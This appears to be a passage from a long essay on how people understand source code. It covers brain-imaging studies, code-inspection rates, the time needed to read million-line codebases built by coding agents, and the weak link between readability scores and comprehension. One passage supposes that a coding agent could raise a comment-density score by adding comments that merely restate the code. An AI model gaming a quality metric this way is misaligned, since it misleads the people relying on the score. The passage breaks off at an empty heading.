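Brain scans seem to offer a more direct way to study understanding. For *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2014), Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues scanned 17 students while they worked out what short programs printed. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises in a brain area a few seconds after the area becomes more active. The researchers compared these scans with scans of the same students looking for syntax errors, which they could find without understanding the program. Five areas, all in the left half of the brain, were more active during comprehension. Earlier research had linked these areas to working memory, attention and language.

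But each of those areas is also active in many other tasks. One of them typically responds when people speak, though nobody in the scanner was speaking. So it is risky to infer from activity in an area associated with language that the programmers were using language.

Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, avoided much of this problem by first using a memory task and a reading task to locate the relevant systems in each person's brain. They then gave 24 people problems in Python and 19 people problems in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children, along with matching problems in ordinary sentences. Code produced a strong response in the "multiple demand" system, a network that people use for many kinds of difficult thinking. The language system responded less to code than to sentences,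 and no more to ScratchJr than to meaningless words.

*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. Compared with scrambled functions, real ones activated a mostly left-sided network that overlapped more with the activity for formal logic than with that for mathematics, language or a simple test of mental control. Ivanova and colleagues consider these results compatible with their own, because Liu's comparison included solving the problem as well as reading the code, and in Ivanova's Python experiment the brain activity for problem-solving was also mostly on the left.

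Together these results make it unlikely that people read code mainly as they read prose. They don't show how many chunks a reader was holding in mind, or whether their mental model was right. Siegmund and colleagues kept data from participants who had shown only that they tried to understand a program. The programs were also tiny, at most 18 lines in their study, partly because people in a scanner read from a small mirror. Nobody can infer from such images what happens in the mind of someone responsible for a large system.

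A cheaper method is to give readers a second task and measure how much their performance on it drops. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines and pressed a button each time a small motor buzzed against their skin, which happened every few seconds. When the students could ask Google's Gemini about the code, they reacted 11.2% more slowly, even after the researchers excluded periods of typing. They didn't rate the work as any more demanding, and they did no better on a quiz afterwards, though most scores were too high to leave much room for improvement. Some of the slowing may come from dividing attention between the code and a chat window. The result still suggests that readers are poor judges of how much they are trying to hold in mind.

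### How quickly the combinations grow

A reader who understands every part of a program may still need to know how the parts affect each other. A program with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Twenty parts have 190 pairs and 1,000 parts have 499,500, so fifty times as many parts means more than 2,600 times as many pairs. Some faults occur only when three parts interact, and 1,000 parts have about 166 million possible groups of three.

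The number of paths through a program grows even faster. One `if` allows two paths, and each further independent `if` doubles the number, so twenty of them give 1,048,576 paths. Someone who spent one minute on each, without stopping, would need about two years.

Most real programs are much less tangled than this. Most pairs never interact, and many paths are impossible because one choice rules out another. If 20 branches each set a separate variable, a reader can consider each variable's two possibilities separately, which makes 40 cases instead of about a million. But she must first know that the branches don't affect each other, and finding that out is part of understanding the program.

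### Boundaries that let a reader forget

Programmers mainly handle these numbers by dividing a program into modules so that readers can ignore most of the combinations. Suppose a programmer groups 1,000 parts into 50 modules of 20. There are then 190 pairs of parts inside each module and 1,225 pairs of modules, for a total of 10,725, about 2% of the original number. This works only if a reader can treat each module as a single part while reading the others.

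Herbert Simon gave the general argument for this in *The Architecture of Complexity* in 1962. He thought that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that the parts within a group affect each other much more strongly than the groups affect one another. He imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take days to even out. To predict the temperature in one room over the next hour, one can more or less ignore the other rooms. To predict it over a week, one needs their average temperatures but not the temperature of each cubicle. Simon's groups closely match the definition of a chunk as a group of strongly associated concepts, so a well-divided program should also be easier to remember.

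David Parnas worked out in 1972 where programmers should put the boundaries between modules. His example was a program that makes an index by rotating the words in each line of a text and listing all the rotated lines in alphabetical order. The obvious design has one module for each step, such as reading, rotating, sorting and printing. But then every module depends on how the program stores the lines, so changing the storage means changing all of them. In Parnas's design, one module stores the lines and the others call it to get the characters they need, so only that module has to change.

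Parnas recommended hiding each difficult or changeable decision inside a module. Someone reading the sorting module would then not need to know about storage. He thought his design was easier to understand, but called this a subjective judgement. The subroutine experiments by Shneiderman and Mayer offer only shaky support for it. Everyday experience supports it more strongly, since programmers routinely use sorting functions and databases without reading the code inside them, and could hardly write large programs otherwise.

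### What crosses the boundaries

Some of the ideas in a program span more than one module. Suppose a shop's software marks customers' records as deleted instead of erasing them. Every function that lists customers has to skip the marked records. A new programmer writes a function that emails advertisements to everyone on record, including people who closed their accounts years ago. Her function does what it appears to do, so she could read every line of it without finding the mistake.

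In 1986, Stanley Letovsky and Elliot Soloway called this kind of arrangement a delocalized plan. They studied professionals modifying a small program and found that readers were likely to misunderstand it where the pieces of a plan were far apart. Readers saw one piece, guessed its purpose from the surrounding code, often sensibly, and didn't look for the rest. This is a failure of chunking as much as of memory, since people can't group lines they don't know exist.

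Parnas's advice would solve the shop's problem, because one module could hide the marked records and give the rest of the program a list without them. But programmers can divide a program in only one way at a time, and a division that keeps the code for one plan together may spread the code for another across several modules. If the shop's modules deal with customers, orders and payments, then the rules for recording errors and checking permissions will probably appear in all three. Programmers call these cross-cutting concerns.

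Parts that share data can interfere with each other even when each is correct. For example, two pieces of a bank's software might each read an account's balance, add a deposit and write the new balance back. Suppose the balance is 100 and the deposits are 20 and 30. If one piece finishes before the other starts, the final balance is 150. If both read the balance before either writes, the second write erases the other piece's deposit, and the final balance is 120 or 130. The two reads and two writes can happen in six different orders, and four of them lose money. If each piece had ten steps, there would be 184,756 possible orders. A database can keep the pieces from interfering by making one deposit wait for the other, provided that every part of the software reads and writes the balance through it.

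Security is difficult for a similar reason. A reader can confirm that a school's software shows students their marks by reading the code that displays them, but to confirm that no student can ever see another's marks, she has to check every way the program could reveal them. Putting the marks behind a single module that checks who is asking helps a great deal, though she still has to make sure that no other code bypasses it.

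A module can leak information through its timing even when its description is accurate. Suppose a function compares a password with a guess, letter by letter, and stops at the first difference. Its description, "returns true if the two match", is correct, but a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the delay can therefore find an eight-letter lower-case password one letter at a time, in at most 208 guesses rather than about 209 billion, although she may have to repeat each guess many times to measure the delay reliably. Programmers prevent this by comparing every letter even after finding a difference. A later reader who knows only what the function returns could easily mistake the extra comparisons for wasted work and remove them.

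## How long would it take people to read a million lines?

Programmers spend far more time trying to understand software than writing it. For decades people estimated, mostly from anecdotes, that understanding took up about half of programmers' time, until researchers began to record what programmers did at their computers. *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, 2015) analysed 197 hours of such recordings from 18 developers, covering keystrokes, mouse movements and changes of window. On average, understanding took up about 70% of the time and editing about 5%. The developers spent nearly three times as long moving and resizing windows as editing code.

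The 70% figure depends heavily on counting pauses as understanding. Minelli and colleagues did this for any pause between actions that lasted from one second to five minutes, and these pauses made up more than 65 of the 70 percentage points. A developer who stopped to read a text message would have raised the figure. But even if half of the pause time was idle, understanding would still have taken more than seven times as long as editing. One PhD student also supplied more than half of the 738 sessions.

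*Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) had a much better sample, following 78 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks, or 3,148 working hours. It also tracked their use of web browsers and document editors, where developers look up errors and read requirements. The developers spent 57.6% of their time on comprehension, 24% on navigation (moving around the code or searching for something) and 5% on editing. The share spent on comprehension ranged from 52% to 64% across seven projects, and was lower for senior developers than for junior ones.

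They treated pauses in the same way, but checked the method against eight hours of screen recordings from two developers. No category differed by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The check wasn't fully independent, because the developers labelled stretches of activity that the software had already marked out.

Xia and colleagues also looked at 200 sessions in which a developer spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. Comments were missing or inadequate in 46% of them, and names were meaningless in 38%. One method read from five files using the names `br1` to `br5`, and developers kept going back to the definitions to see which was which, which is consistent with the tracing experiments. In 30 sessions the developer eventually added comments to the code.

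In a 40-hour week, 57.6% is 23 hours, and some of that time went on web pages and documents. So even people whose main activity is understanding software spend far less than a full work week reading code.

### How fast a reviewer can go

These recordings don't show how many lines anyone read, so they don't give a reading speed. The usual figures come from code inspection, in which people read a program to find its faults. The inspection rate is the number of lines a reviewer reads per hour.

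In 1976, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* set out a formal method he had used at IBM. About four people study the code separately, then meet to go through all of it and look for errors. For systems code, such as parts of an operating system, he suggested 125 lines an hour for the private study and 150 for the meeting. He advised holding at most two sessions a day, each no longer than two hours, because teams find fewer errors as they tire. A team at the insurer Aetna worked much faster on business software, preparing at 709 lines an hour and inspecting at 539, though this was a single program of 4,439 statements.

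The best-known later figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to the company's conferencing software for ten months, ending in May 2006. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers found fewer faults per thousand lines when they went faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. The analysts thought a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably wasn't looking at the code at all. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* quotes the finding that above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer faults per line than average in 87% of cases.

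The company that sold Cisco its reviewing software did the analysis. Nobody assigned reviewers to go fast or slow, so some may have gone quickly because the code was simple and had few faults to find. The developers also seem to have exceeded the limit that the study led to, which was 400 lines at a time. They covered 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews, an average of 1,280 each, although a few very large reviews could account for much of that.

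Better evidence would also include the faults that reviewers missed. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) used the results of later testing to estimate how well several hundred inspections had worked, and people then used the model to set recommended rates. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Review rate still made a difference after they controlled for the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the faults in their code, so 200 seems a reasonable figure for a careful rate, although a careful reader can still miss many faults.

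### One pass through a million lines

At 200 lines an hour, a million lines take 5,000 hours. Someone who works 225 eight-hour days a year has 1,800 hours, so a single pass would take nearly three person-years. But nobody can inspect code for eight hours a day. With Fagan's limit of four hours, the pass would take one reader more than five and a half years.

| Lines per hour | Hours for a million lines | Years at eight hours a day | Years at four hours a day |
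|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8,000 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A full inspection takes far more work because several people read the same code. At Fagan's rates for systems code, four people would need about 58,700 person-hours, or roughly 33 person-years, to prepare for and attend the meetings. The meetings alone would take more than seven years.

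An organisation with enough money could split the reading among fifty people. At 200 lines an hour and four hours a day, they would finish in five weeks, but each would have read only 20,000 lines, or 2% of the system. If two pieces of code that depend on each other lie in random places, the chance that the same person has read both is also about 2%. Giving each reader whole modules improves the odds considerably, but it doesn't help much with rules that apply in every module, such as the shop's rule about skipping deleted customers.

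The fifty readers would need to write summaries and explain their parts to one another, and the 5,000 hours don't include that work. Levy and Feitelson interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers for *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, and argue that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding code.

The calculation also assumes that every line is worth reading. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of 18 applications that pairs of students built with coding agents, reports an extreme exception in which 136,991 of one project's 137,733 lines were never used. At 200 lines an hour, reading the whole project would take 689 hours, while reading only the 742 lines that were used would take less than four. A reader would first have to identify those lines, though tools can do some of that work.

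### Reading only what seems relevant

In practice, programmers avoid reading most of a large program. Xia and colleagues describe a developer who spent 30 minutes looking for a bug in a class of more than 2,000 lines. Reading the whole class at 200 lines an hour would have taken more than ten hours, so he presumably skipped or skimmed nearly all of it.

Whether selective reading is wise depends on the program and the task. In the study that Wyrich describes, which David Littman and colleagues first presented in 1986, the systematic readers did better than the selective ones.

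In 1991 Koenemann and Robertson, in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, gave 12 experts a 636-line text-formatting program and asked each to make one of four changes. The experts had to request the code and documentation one piece at a time, so the researchers knew exactly what each expert had looked at. None of them read systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of the program's procedures, containing less than a third of its lines, and never came across any mention of another 24%. They finished in 15 to 44 minutes, whereas reading the whole program at 200 lines an hour would have taken more than three hours.

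Most of them did well, though some missed interactions with distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson thought the experts would have noticed most of these as soon as they ran the changed program, which the experiment didn't allow. They also thought people in the earlier study had read systematically because their program was much smaller. That is plausible, since a larger program takes more work to read in full, while the change someone has to make may be no bigger. Only an experiment with the same task in programs of different sizes could confirm it.

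Reading a third of the million lines would still take about 1,670 hours at 200 lines an hour. The share a reader needs probably falls as programs grow, or nobody could maintain the larger ones. One project in the Chinese study had 11 million lines and 115 developers. Divided equally, that is almost 96,000 lines each, or about 480 hours of reading at the same rate.

Selective reading suits someone making a particular change, because she can work out from the change where to start. When one of the experts had to centre the page headers, he could search for the code that printed headers. An auditor checking whether a system does anything dangerous has fewer clues about where to look, because the dangerous code could be anywhere, including in procedures with dull names. In the 1991 experiment, a quarter of the procedures were not looked at by any of the experts. Most of these were trivial, such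 as one that picked the larger of two numbers, but some were complex and important.

### Readers forget, and code changes

A person who took five and a half years to read a system would have forgotten much of the beginning by the end. Jacob Krüger and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they still were with code they had worked on, and compared their answers with records of their edits. Familiarity faded over time, and the answers partly fitted the forgetting curve that psychologists use for other kinds of memory. Developers tended to remember code better if they had edited it more often or written more of it themselves.

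These are people's own estimates of what they remember, and they may be too high. They also come from people who had written or changed the code. Someone who has only read it once, as an auditor would, has had less practice with it and will probably forget it sooner.

Meanwhile, other people and machines keep changing the code, so a reader can remember a function perfectly and still be wrong about what it does now. This may be a bigger problem when machines write the code. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) compared about 110,000 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes to a program, and found that agent-written code changed more after it was added than human-written code did. Someone who reads a system over several years would have to keep returning to the parts she had finished.

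### A million lines in five months

Coding agents can now write a million lines far faster than a small team can read them. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code. Lopopolo's team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team began with three engineers and grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product by then, and Lopopolo estimated that it took a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand.

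An engineer on the team described a task and Codex carried it out, sometimes working for more than six hours while the engineer slept. Codex reviewed its own change, asked other agents to review it, dealt with their comments, and repeated this until they approved it. People could also review the change but didn't have to, and the team gradually left almost all reviewing to agents. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection generally.

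The team arranged the repository for Codex to read first and people second. Codex couldn't see what engineers knew or had agreed in a chat, so the team had Codex write those things down in the repository. A file of about 100 lines pointed each agent to the design documents, plans and quality ratings. Automatic checks stopped any part of the program from depending on parts it wasn't supposed to use. Lopopolo admits that the code doesn't always match people's stylistic preferences, but thinks this is fine if the code is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents.

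Some of this should help people too. Newcomers want a short map of a system, and Parnas recommended that human programmers keep strict boundaries between modules. But the team had Codex write the documentation as well as the code, and documentation can only help people understand a system if they read it.

Five months contain about 105 working days, so the repository grew by about 9,500 lines each working day. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would have taken about 48 hours a day. That would have required six people reading for eight hours each, or twelve keeping to Fagan's limit of four hours, and the team never had more than seven people. The average pull request added about 670 lines, more than the Cisco analysts thought anyone should review at once, and Lopopolo reports 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At 200 lines an hour, each engineer would have had to read for nearly 12 hours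 a day. At 500 lines an hour, the team's daily total falls to 19 hours, which would still take almost five people reading for four hours each.

The million lines include tests, documentation and internal tools as well as the product, and Lopopolo doesn't give the proportions. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company codebase in which 182,000 of about 406,000 lines were tests. If the proportion was the same at OpenAI, skipping the tests would cut the daily reading from 48 hours to about 26. But a team that relies on tests because it can't read all the code has a good reason to read the tests. The total leaves out any code that agents wrote and later replaced, which a person reviewing each change as it arrived would also have had to read.

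Lopopolo writes that human capacity for quality assurance became the bottleneck as Codex produced more code. This is a first-hand report, but he doesn't describe or quantify a backlog of unread changes. The team responded by letting Codex run the application, look at its screens and search its logs, so it could do more of the checking itself.

Codex also copied patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The team then wrote down its principles and set agents to look for violations and propose repairs. Lopopolo says a reviewer can deal with most of these repairs in less than a minute, but someone reading 200 lines an hour gets through only about three lines in a minute.

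The account comes from the company that sells Codex and gives no figures for faults. It does show that a small team can build and run a system this size for five months without reading most of its code. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years, the period in which Naur would have expected trouble.

### ArtCraft

ArtCraft, an open-source project that set out to rebuild programs such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD with coding agents, grew even faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the project received 11,760 commits (recorded changes) and reached 2,633,601 lines in the first 12 days of its public history. Reading those lines once at 200 an hour would take more than 13,000 hours, or over seven person-years. Some of the work predates those 12 days, because several of the applications arrived with earlier commits.

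Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch followed the project until mid-November 2026, and Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) gives their main results. Within six weeks, the first seven applications to launch averaged about half a million lines, including tests, and the two largest had about 900,000. Agents wrote nearly all of the initial code. Outside contributors, many of whom also used agents, then took over most of the work. Between 30% and 40% of all commits and pull requests were bug fixes, up to twice the share early in popular projects that predate coding agents.

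These figures measure how much code there was, but the applications were far from finished. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones Says They Are “Not Anywhere Close to Ready”* (2026) reported that the developer said in October that they were "not anywhere close to ready". The project's roadmap put its Photoshop replacement at 45% ready for real work.

ArtCraft had plenty of potential readers, since each of the first seven applications had about 300 commit authors after six weeks. At 200 lines an hour, half a million lines would take 2,500 hours to read, or a little over eight hours per author if they divided the reading equally. Nobody has shown that they did this, and it seems unlikely, since people usually join an open-source project to fix or add something specific.

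Approving changes can't be spread so widely, because only people with the right permissions can merge them. After the press took notice of ArtCraft, outside activity rose within four days from 500 to about 1,500 commits and pull requests a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 250 hours a day. Sobania and Briesch didn't study reviewing, so we can't conclude that ArtCraft had a huge backlog. Rupture Brief Tech found no record of how many reviewers there were or how many submissions they had turned away.

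OpenAI's team and ArtCraft are both unusual, but smaller companies face the same problem. Five developers at one such company work on the 406,000-line codebase with all the tests. An agent on another platform built the first version, which the company imported in July 2026 in a single commit of about 241,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, the five developers would have needed about six full working weeks to read that commit, even if they had divided it among themselves. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* reports that many of the defects in that code came to light only when the system ran under real load with real data.

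## Do readability scores show whether code will be understood?

A tool can score every function in a million-line system without anyone reading the code. Development teams use these scores to choose which code to simplify, and an auditor might hope to use them as evidence that people will be able to understand a system. That works only if people understand code with good scores better. Researchers have tested this on short pieces of code.

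Some readability scores are based on people's opinions. For a 2010 paper, Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer had 120 students rate the readability of 100 short pieces of Java. They then trained a model to predict whether people would find a piece of code readable, using countable features such as loops, comments, blank lines and line length. The length of the longest line mattered most. Other researchers later improved on the model, one group by using fewer features and another by adding visual ones, such as how symbols line up on the screen.

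These models predict how people rate code, and nobody checked whether Buse and Weimer's students had understood the code they rated. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives a four-line example of readable code that is hard to understand. The code fetches a website's cookie, writes it to a log and attaches it to a request. It is short and has clear names, so any of the models would score it as readable. But a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell from these lines whether `getCookie(url)` might return nothing or cause an error.

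### Counting branches

Other scores are based on how many places a program can branch. Thomas McCabe proposed the best-known one, cyclomatic complexity, in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a function, which are the smallest set of paths from which one can build all the others. For an ordinary function, this equals the number of decisions plus one. A function with twenty independent `if`s therefore has a cyclomatic complexity of only 21, even though it has about a million possible paths.

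Critics complained that this counts a decision inside three loops the same as one that stands alone. In 2017 SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, introduced an alternative called cognitive complexity. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) summarises its rules. Each loop, `if` or similar break in the top-to-bottom flow adds one point, plus another for every level of nesting around it. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds no points.

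The sorting function from earlier has an `if` inside a loop inside another loop, so the two measures come out as follows:

| Part of the function | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0 |
| Outer loop | 1 | 1 |
| Inner loop | 1 | 2 |
| `if` inside both loops | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

If the two loops and the `if` came one after another, the cyclomatic complexity would still be 4, but the cognitive complexity would fall to 3. By default, SonarSource's tool reports functions with a cognitive complexity above 15 as too complex.

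The square-root function with the mysterious constant has no loops or branches, so it gets the best possible scores, a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a cognitive complexity of 0. The odd averaging program also scores better than the ordinary one on both measures, even though it fooled most students. It lacks the `if` inside the ordinary program's loop, which adds one cyclomatic point and two cognitive points.

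### Scores against tests of comprehension

A few awkward examples don't show that a score is useless on average. Scalabrino and colleagues ran a much broader test. In it, 63 people tried to understand 50 Java methods (functions) of 30 to 70 lines from ten real systems. Most participants were bachelor's students, and 13 were professionals. They could look at related code and search the web. When someone clicked "I understood the method", the code disappeared and three questions appeared: what a name meant, what a call to another part of the system did, and why the method used an outside component.

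The researchers compared 444 of these attempts with 121 measures. Of the measures, 105 described the code, including cyclomatic complexity and the features of the readability models, and the rest described the documentation and the reader's likely familiarity with the code. None of the 121 correlated more than weakly with whether people said they understood, how long they took or how many questions they got right. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 51 of the remaining 73 measures had at most a negligible correlation with any outcome. The strongest correlation with correct answers was the opposite of what would be expected, since people did slightly worse on code with a more coherent vocabulary.

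Combining measures helps a little. In 2018 Asher Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, smaller version of the same data and built a model to predict whether a reader would understand a method. Scalabrino and colleagues report that it scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Trockman's group found this encouraging and thought a useful measure was feasible with more data. With more data, Scalabrino and colleagues reached 0.72, but their best model still misjudged a third of the attempts. Their predictions of reading time were off by an average of about two minutes, while the average time people took to read a method was less than two and a half minutes.

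Muñoz Barón and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion about cognitive complexity, which was not among the 121 measures. They pooled data from ten earlier studies, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations by readers. The table gives the size of the correlations, ignoring their direction:

| Outcome | Best of the 121 measures | Cognitive complexity, pooled studies |
|---|---|---|
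| Time taken | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Reader's own judgement | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Much of the disagreement about time probably comes from the method. Scalabrino and colleagues compared each measure with individual attempts, whereas Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged the results of everyone who had read the same piece of code. Averaging removes the differences between readers, which are large. In Scalabrino's data, results varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. The two groups also used different correlation coefficients, but converting the 0.11 to the other scale only raises it to about 0.17. So a score may predict a group's average time fairly well but still be a poor predictor of whether a particular engineer will understand the code.

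The correlation of 0.54 would account for only about 29% of the variation in average times. Part of that may be the time it takes to read more lines, since functions with more branches also tend to be longer. Just two of the ten data sets contained any code that scored above 15, so there is little evidence about the functions that SonarSource's tool is meant to flag.

Cognitive complexity had almost no overall correlation with correct answers, though correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.52 to 0.57. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people keep working on difficult code until they are confident of their answer, so they take longer but don't make more mistakes. That is plausible for a short function and a patient reader. It would also mean that the score measures how long a function takes to understand, rather than whether readers will understand it.

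Other tests were also discouraging. Lavazza, Abualkishik and Liu found that cognitive complexity tracked understanding about as well as older measures, and adding it to their models made almost no difference. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an experiment that had linked features of code to understanding, but did not find the link again. It used the same code, but in another country and with bachelor's students instead of master's students. *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics* reports that both McCabe's measure and SonarSource's often differ considerably from the complexity programmers perceive.

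Brain scans hint at what the scores leave out. The pooled analysis found no relationship between cognitive complexity and brain activity, but it covered only 12 pieces of code. Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021), in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, scanned 19 people reading short pieces of code and compared the results with more than 41 measures. The measures explained the readers' responses only to a limited degree. Text length drove attention, and a larger vocabulary put more load on working memory, which fits the results of the tracing experiments.

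### Readers who think they understand

People are poor judges of whether they understand code, so asking them is not a reliable alternative to a readability score. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out step by step how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

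Something similar seems to happen with code. In Scalabrino's experiment, people said they had understood the method in about 69% of attempts. In nearly three in ten of those cases, or about 20% of all attempts, they then got fewer than two of the three questions right. Some of them may have understood the method but forgotten a detail once the code disappeared, or understood it without needing to know what an abbreviation stood for. Still, this is a high failure rate for a test taken immediately after reading.

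The researchers also interviewed five developers about four of the methods. One developer said he understood a method, but when he had to describe precisely what it did, he realised he didn't know why it contained a loop, much like the participants in Rozenblit and Keil's study. Four of the five failed to understand another method, though one of those four called it understandable. The developers also disagreed about what makes code hard to understand. One thought the nested conditions in a method were simple and helped him follow it, while another said the nesting made the same method hard to understand.

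A displayed score can influence people's judgements of how hard code is to understand. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) gave 43 students three Java methods with five inputs each. The students had to work out what each method would actually return and what its documentation said it should return. Next to each method was an invented score for how hard the code was to understand. Twenty students saw a 4 out of 10 for every method, and the other 23 saw an 8.

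The students then rated the difficulty of the three methods. Those who had seen a 4 gave an average total of 15.4 out of 30, compared with 20.8 for those who had seen an 8. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Both groups averaged 0.37 out of 1 on a combined measure of speed and correctness. The number changed how difficult the code seemed but had no detectable effect on how well the students understood it. However, the experiment was too small to rule out even a moderate effect on understanding.

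Developers' agreement with a readability measure, which companies like to use as evidence for it, is weaker evidence when the developers have already seen the scores. SonarSource reported that developers had a 77% acceptance rate for cognitive complexity, based on whether teams on 22 open-source projects fixed the code it flagged. But those developers had seen the scores before they decided what to fix. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) warns about validating a measure by showing it to developers and asking if they agree, and recommends objective tests of understanding wherever a study allows them.

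### Good scores for machine-written code

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that code from language models got about the same readability scores as human-written code, and slightly better ones in many settings. The advantage was less evident on problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, where people often have well-practised and concise solutions to copy. Similar scores are roughly what one would expect from models that learned largely from human code.

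Researchers are also trying to make models produce more readable code. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) measures readability by comment density, naming and cyclomatic complexity, but acknowledges that readability is subjective. Comment density is a risky target because an agent can raise it by adding comments that restate the code. Shneiderman and Mayer's students did better with a short description of the program's purpose than with comments throughout, but the version with comments throughout would score higher on comment density.

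*LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which agents' changes for readability often worsened traditional quality scores, and gives this as a reason to combine several measures. Combining them could make it harder for an agent to score well just by adding comments, but it wouldn't show which changes helped people understand the code. That requires testing readers on the code before and after the changes.

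### From seventy lines to a million

All these tests used very small pieces of code, as do most experiments on comprehension. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) covers 95 experiments from 1979 to 2019 in which people had to work out the meaning of code from its lines. The median experiment had 34 participants and nine pieces of code, and in just over half of the papers all the participants were students. Researchers aimed for pieces of, for example, 3 to 24 lines, 30 to 70 lines or 50 to 100 lines. Only three of the 95 experiments used private code from industry.

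Researchers have good reasons to use short pieces of code. Participants must be able to finish in a reasonable time, and longer code brings in more differences that an experiment can't control. But short code also leaves out much of what makes large systems hard to understand. In 19 of the studies, the researchers wanted self-contained code that people could read without knowing the rest of a program. Studies that use such code can't test whether readers would overlook a rule in a distant module or two parts that interfere with each other.

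A million lines is more than 14,000 times as long as the longest method in Scalabrino's experiment. Anyone who says that a large system with good scores will be easier to understand than one with bad scores, or that simplifying its functions one by one will make the whole safer to change, is therefore extrapolating. The discouraging results are also hard to extend to large systems. All five developers in the interviews mentioned the quality of names, and four mentioned readability and comments, even though the measurements showed hardly any effect. Scalabrino and colleagues suggest that unreadable code may tire people over a long period, which a task lasting a few minutes would miss.

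People have barely tested the measures of understandability that exist for whole systems. Scalabrino and colleagues describe one based on how a project divides its files among directories. By that measure, 19 open-source projects mostly became more understandable over time, but nobody evaluated the measure itself. Another, calculated from features of a program's design, rated two applications as less understandable as they grew. Its designers compared its results with 13 evaluators' opinions of overall quality, which doesn't test whether anyone understood the program.

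A function with a good readability score will probably be quick to read, so an auditor could use the scores to set aside more time for the complicated functions. But even if good scores throughout a system let her read carefully at 400 lines an hour instead of 200, a bigger speedup than any of these studies would justify, a single pass through a million lines would still take 2,500 hours.

Programmers can also improve the scores by moving difficulty to places the tool doesn't measure. Splitting the sorting function into three, with one loop or `if` in each, lowers the highest cognitive complexity of any function from 6 to 1. The program does the same thing, but a reader must now follow the calls between the three functions to see that it sorts. The shop's faulty function for emailing customers contains only a loop and scores 1, and adding the missing check for deleted customers would raise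 its score to 3.

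## What do careful reviewers miss?

People can read code correctly, know what it is for, and still miss a mistake in it. For *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change to a shop's software. One function was meant, according to its comment, to give a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4. But the code gave the discount only at levels greater than 2 and less than 5, so customers at level 2 paid full price. Of the 106 reviewers, 52 noticed the mistake.

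The condition isn't hard to read, and the others presumably knew what a discount is. But to notice the fault, they also had to compare the code with the comment and think to try a 2.

People can also notice a fault in code they don't understand. A reviewer who knows that attackers can now quickly break MD5, an old method of scrambling passwords, can object as soon as she sees the name, without following the code around it. So an auditor who learns that someone has read a program, or even understands it fairly well, still doesn't know how many of its faults that person would have found.

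### What code review is for

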